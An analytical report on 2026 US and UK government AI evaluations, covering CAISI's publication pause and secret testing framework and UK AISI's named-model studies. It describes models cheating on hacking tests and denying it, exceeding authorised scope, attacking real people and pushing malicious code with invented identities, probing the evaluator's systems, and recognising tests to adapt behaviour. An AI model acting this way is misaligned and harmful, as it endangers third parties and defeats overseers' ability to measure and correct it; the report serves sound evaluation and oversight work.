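Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, which they attributed to how the model was hosted.

They found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven of ten.

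One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average number of steps is the better measure. The institutes qualified what a success would mean, noting that the simulated network had no defenders, imposed no penalty for noisy behaviour and contained a deliberate route for the attacker.

The report says that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone. On the same benchmark, the joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent, while CAISI's report earlier that month gave it 21.4 percent with a standard error of 0.9. Neither report explains the change. A difference that large suggests that how testers run a benchmark can matter more than the standard error they report.

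### The reported order to stop publishing

Both July reports came out after White House officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the instruction on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. The pause was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI security. Officials were worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models for the government's own use.

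The White House has not published the order or explained its terms. A spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) that open findings help other researchers. He also praised the institute for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and for warning businesses about DeepSeek's security flaws, an argument for publication that an administration competing with China could accept.

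The July reports are hard to reconcile with a complete ban. Perhaps the pause was brief, or perhaps it never covered Chinese models, which the president's 2025 AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate publicly. The second explanation fits the July reports better, since both were about Chinese models, but it does not explain the news coverage in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said that the institute had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why.

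The institute seems to have stopped publishing its own reports on named models, but it has not stopped publishing altogether. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the institute's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not do alone. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the institute. FedScoop reported that Scale had run about 30 leading models on it, and that most of the time the models answered questions even when they recognised that the information could be misused. The government had chosen the subject, but Scale published the findings.

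The institute was poorly placed to resist. According to ABC News, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In 1953, by contrast, the Commerce Department had to confront a director whom thousands of scientists were ready to defend in order to silence the Bureau of Standards on batteries.

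### The testing framework that nobody can read

The executive order of 2 June set up a separate, two-part system for American developers. The first part, according to Budd's letter, is a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, run by the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The second is a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it more widely.

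The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not released the document or said how it would measure models or when companies would start using the framework. An official told Axios that the framework was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

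Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. According to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which is one party's account, the group requested the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the criteria the government uses to decide who gets early access to a model. It did not request the classified benchmarks or the thresholds.

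Evaluators have good reason to hide test questions and details that would help an attacker, but that reason does not apply to the rules of the procedure. NIST keeps its face photographs secret but publishes how developers enter the test, how it scores them and what it will do with the results. A company considering the framework could read the terms privately, but its competitors, customers and investors could not.

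The complaint also shows how much can depend on a government judgment about a named model. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to Anthropic, and as a result Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were suspended worldwide within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A consumer magazine's "Not Acceptable" ratings never took a product off the market that fast, and its readers could at least see the reasons for them.

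The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly all of the important content. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the cyber director's office then declined to hand over key documents. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had signatories from across the political spectrum. They included the free-market R Street Institute and Public Citizen, which also campaigns against the secrecy rules that protect manufacturers of household goods.

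### Why the reports name Chinese products

The most innocent explanation for the choice of models is that the Chinese ones are easier to access. CAISI can download the leading Chinese models without asking anyone because they are open-weight, while the best American models are closed. An American developer that dislikes a report could refuse to cooperate next time.

But CAISI had access to American models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that these cover tests before and after release. The GLM-5.2 report contains scores for American models with their filters switched off, a configuration the public cannot obtain. CAISI named these models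 and published their scores, but only for comparison with a Chinese model. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss the same way in 2025, although OpenAI could not have prevented a separate report on that model because its weights are open.

The institute published two such reports in late 2024, under its original name. It wrote them with the British institute, and they covered American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes tested both models before release but published the reports afterwards. The US institute depended on the developers' goodwill then as well. NIST's list of the institute's announcements up to June 2026 shows no similar report since the name changed in 2025.

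The institute's mandate explains more, because the AI Action Plan specifically told it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the institute should assess the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but mentions security vulnerabilities and hidden malicious behaviour only for adversaries' systems. One sensible reason to start with Chinese models is that their developers may tell customers less. Z.ai, for example, had published no results of its own on hacking, security or safeguards. But the mandate does not forbid a public report on an American model, and the part about capabilities plainly allows one.

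That leaves policy as the main reason for the missing American reports. The administration decided which evaluations the institute had to publish, reportedly ordered a pause in the rest, and built a framework for American developers under which test results stay with the government. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models that are not openly released. In practice, the products the government tests in private are mostly American, and it has published its reports on Chinese ones.

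The selection limits what a buyer can do with the scores for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, though it does not make them less accurate. A hospital deciding whether to use a Chinese model can learn a good deal about its security from CAISI, but a hospital choosing between two American models has only the American results that CAISI included for comparison. The selection also lets Chinese developers easily answer any bad result by saying that the Commerce Department does not publish reports on its own country's companies.

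## The UK AI Security Institute's reports on American models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes reports devoted to named American models, which its American counterpart has not done since 2024. Many of its recent findings are unflattering. The companies supply the models voluntarily. In August 2026, AISI had to report that models had acted against real people during one of its own tests.

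### From unnamed to named models

The first findings from AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, did not name the models. Its February 2024 statement of method did not rule out naming them, but the examples in it, such as the biased career advice, referred only to "an LLM" (a large language model). The institute also gave developers its feedback with no warranty of accuracy, which was candid in a field with almost no agreed standards.

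UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, covering hacking, chemistry, biology and the strength of safeguards. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reported that the most capable models solved more than half of a set of hacking exercises meant for high-school students. It did not name the models. The National Bureau of Standards did much the same in 1951, when it listed battery additives by code.

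AISI first named the models it had tested in two reports written with the US institute in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* summarises the reports, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research, but that its safeguards were less robust and AISI found several ways round them. Raconteur counted only these two detailed evaluations, while AISI had tested 22 models without naming them.

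UK AISI's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows a change in how it reports on models. In November 2025, AISI wrote about the alignment of three named Anthropic models, or whether they reliably act as intended. The next month, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled two years of research on more than 30 systems. Pooled results help a government see how fast the technology is advancing, but they don't help anyone choose between two products.

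Named reports became common in 2026. Some were about capability, including the joint report on China's Kimi K3 and a finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. A developer may not mind such publicity, because it also advertises a powerful product, but has more reason to mind a report that its model cheats.

### What voluntary access provides

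Because developers cooperate, AISI can test models before release and with some of their filters switched off. It can also read some models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. A tester without such access may miss a dangerous ability or credit a model with one it doesn't have. AISI has also argued that state bodies are especially well placed to judge risks to national security.

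Developers decide how much access AISI gets to their models. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its study of how models reason about cheating because it did not have full access to their reasoning. It also has partnerships with companies whose models it may test, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. An institute that wants early access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of that developer's current models.

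AISI's 2026 reports don't seem gentle, and OpenAI publicly thanked it after one of the most unfavourable. But outsiders cannot know what AISI decided not to publish. A company that declines to cooperate may also escape attention, like the face recognition companies that never entered NIST's tests. And since AISI is part of a government department, as the Bureau of Standards was, a minister could presumably stop a report too.

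### Cheating in hacking tests

On 21 July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models cheat. In its hacking tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. The model is supposed to hack, but only certain targets and within certain rules. The study defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

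AISI used another language model to read the full record of each run and mark any cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cases people had already found by hand. AISI still treats its cheating figures as lower bounds. It also reviews the records behind its published capability scores by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those scores.

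Every model in the study attempted to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates below, from 475 runs of each model. The margins of error are calculated from these rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | ± 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | ± 3.0 points |
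| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | ± 2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | ± 2.6 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | ± 2.4 points |

Models from the same company cheated at rates too similar to rank. The difference between the companies is probably real, because OpenAI's three models cheated in 12.7 percent of runs and Anthropic's two in 8.4 percent, a gap of more than three standard errors. But this calculation treats every run as independent. If the 475 runs were repeated attempts at a much smaller number of tasks, the true margins of error would be wider. "Every model" also refers to only five models from two developers.

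More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains its models, not just on how capable they are. This fits the gap between the two companies, though two companies is a small sample.

Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI noted that a model that called its action permitted may have misunderstood the rules. Constantin is less careful, writing that most "would not admit" to doing anything wrong, which suggests deliberate denial. The chain of thought was no more reliable, since models often cheated without mentioning it there, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

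Cheating is also a measurement problem for a testing institute, because a model that finds the answer by a shortcut looks more capable than it is. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models.

There is little sign that the study changed any product. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, came out six weeks later, and the company reported that it was better at staying within its authorised scope. But OpenAI attributed the improvement partly to the mix of data used in the first stage of training, which it almost certainly chose before July. Others had also reported such cheating more than a year earlier, so developers already had some warning.

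### Agents that acted against real people

Four days after the cheating study came out, AISI began to lose control of a test that compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them across 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took actions outside the test that were aimed at real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, records 19 such actions.

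| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who caught the code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the model's actions caused harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

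Mythos 5 clearly behaved worst, but the table makes comparisons between the models look more precise than they are. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on the internet that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also used something that another company's agent had left behind. The five other models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in one run in ten would have no incidents in nine runs 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹).

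AISI accepted part of the blame. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what they must not do with it. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters, as testers commonly do when they measure capability. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. A general security alarm picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

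XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some of the instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In 7 of 10 runs with this error, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network. Agents also went beyond the test in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the error does not fully explain their behaviour.

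AISI conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. This is harder to excuse because of an earlier incident described in its cheating study. In a hacking test that was also impossible to solve because of a configuration error, the model used the open internet to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI then strengthened those systems but kept giving agents the same internet access.

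The report came out a week after AISI discovered the incident, whereas the US product safety agency took 44 days to warn about Peloton's treadmill. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, only one day before publication, although OpenAI's account agrees with AISI's on the main facts. AISI was also investigating itself, which is a more awkward problem. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

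The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its most dangerous hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October, AISI was able to resume most of its testing.

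### How OpenAI and Anthropic replied

OpenAI published its reply on the same day as AISI's report. OpenAI (2026) described its model's two actions in more detail than AISI had, and stressed that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use. Partly because of a separate incident at Irregular, a private testing company, OpenAI also promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

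OpenAI has a fair interest in how testers handle a model with its filters off. But the review would also let a company that had just received a bad result reconsider what the tester may do next time. Much more of the reply was about test environments than about why the model had behaved as it did.

Anthropic judged its own product more harshly. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examined all nine runs in which Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions. This investigation is the clearest case of AISI's influence on a developer, because Anthropic would have had no such runs to investigate without AISI's test.

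AISI can't be credited with all of Anthropic's search for similar incidents, because Anthropic had evidently begun before AISI published anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company disclosed three incidents from other tests on 30 July, five days before AISI's report, after searching about 141,000 records. It found a fourth in August while preparing records for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million.

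### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the model "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had run both models on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in a simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, a difference too large to put down to chance if the flags were independent.

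On 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Mythos 5 had attempted one in July. Gooding reports that the targets in AISI's test were simulated maintainers of open-source software.

Both results could be right. OpenAI's figure covers a wide range of programming tasks, about one in 1,600 of which raised a serious flag, while AISI looked for one kind of misconduct. A model can improve on average and get worse in a rare situation, just as some SUVs protected the driver well and the front passenger badly. Someone who read only that Astra was better aligned would not have known about the exception.

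OpenAI revised the model's safety report on 9 September, 19 days before AISI published its finding, to add that an absence of observed failures does not show a model to be reliable in every setting. The timing therefore does not suggest that AISI's September report changed OpenAI's account of the model, though AISI tests models before their release and may have shared results privately earlier. OpenAI attributes Astra's stricter security controls largely to a July incident in which its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

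### Did the model think it was real?

AISI recreated the July test in simulation to examine whether a model's attacks are less worrying when it believes its targets are imaginary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers.

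UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also reports that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not make it attack less often. Perhaps the model did not believe the statement. But if it had been attacking mainly because it believed nobody was real, the statement should have had some effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, because in July the people were real and Mythos 5 attacked anyway. Believing it is in a simulation is a poor excuse if a model can convince itself of this when the situation is real.

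AISI and Anthropic both published their investigations on 23 October. XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models far less aggressive. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the difference. AISI could not rule out that the newer models were being careful because they recognised the test.

### Why test recognition weakens the findings

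OpenAI has also described this problem in its own models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Unrealistic data or responses from software tools can reveal that a scenario is a test. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name.

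Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory. A language model can recognise a test without anyone designing it to, because it can draw conclusions from small clues, which is part of what makes it useful.

Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share *q* of runs, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *u* when it does not. The tester measures:

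measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × u

If the model behaves with ordinary users as it does when it doesn't recognise a test, the rate that matters to them is *u*. The figures below are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model | Model that is careless in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it recognises the test (*q*) | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Misconduct when it recognises the test (*a*) | 0% | 0% | 30% |
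| Misconduct when it does not (*u*) | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Measured rate | 10% | 2% | 17.5% |

The newer model looks five times better than the older one in the test, but a customer would see no difference. The third model is the safest in use, even though it looks worst in the test. Test recognition can therefore make a behavioural finding too favourable or too harsh, whereas Volkswagen's software could only make the car's results too favourable.

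A tester can check the chain of thought for signs that the model recognises a test. OpenAI does this, and distinguishes a model that only reasons about how it will be graded from one that acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. But this catches only what the model writes down, so if a newer model recognised tests without mentioning it, a tester could mistake the change for better behaviour. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

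Tests are harder to recognise when they resemble ordinary use. In June 2026 AISI introduced RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. AISI based it on how real users ask the question, in five languages and in text and speech.

AISI found in July that it is much harder to make a dangerous situation look ordinary without putting real people at risk. The alternative is to study what models do for customers, which would be like measuring a car's emissions on the road. OpenAI says it now monitors Astra for misconduct whenever it uses software tools for customers. The monitoring records belong to OpenAI, so AISI would need the company's permission to check them.
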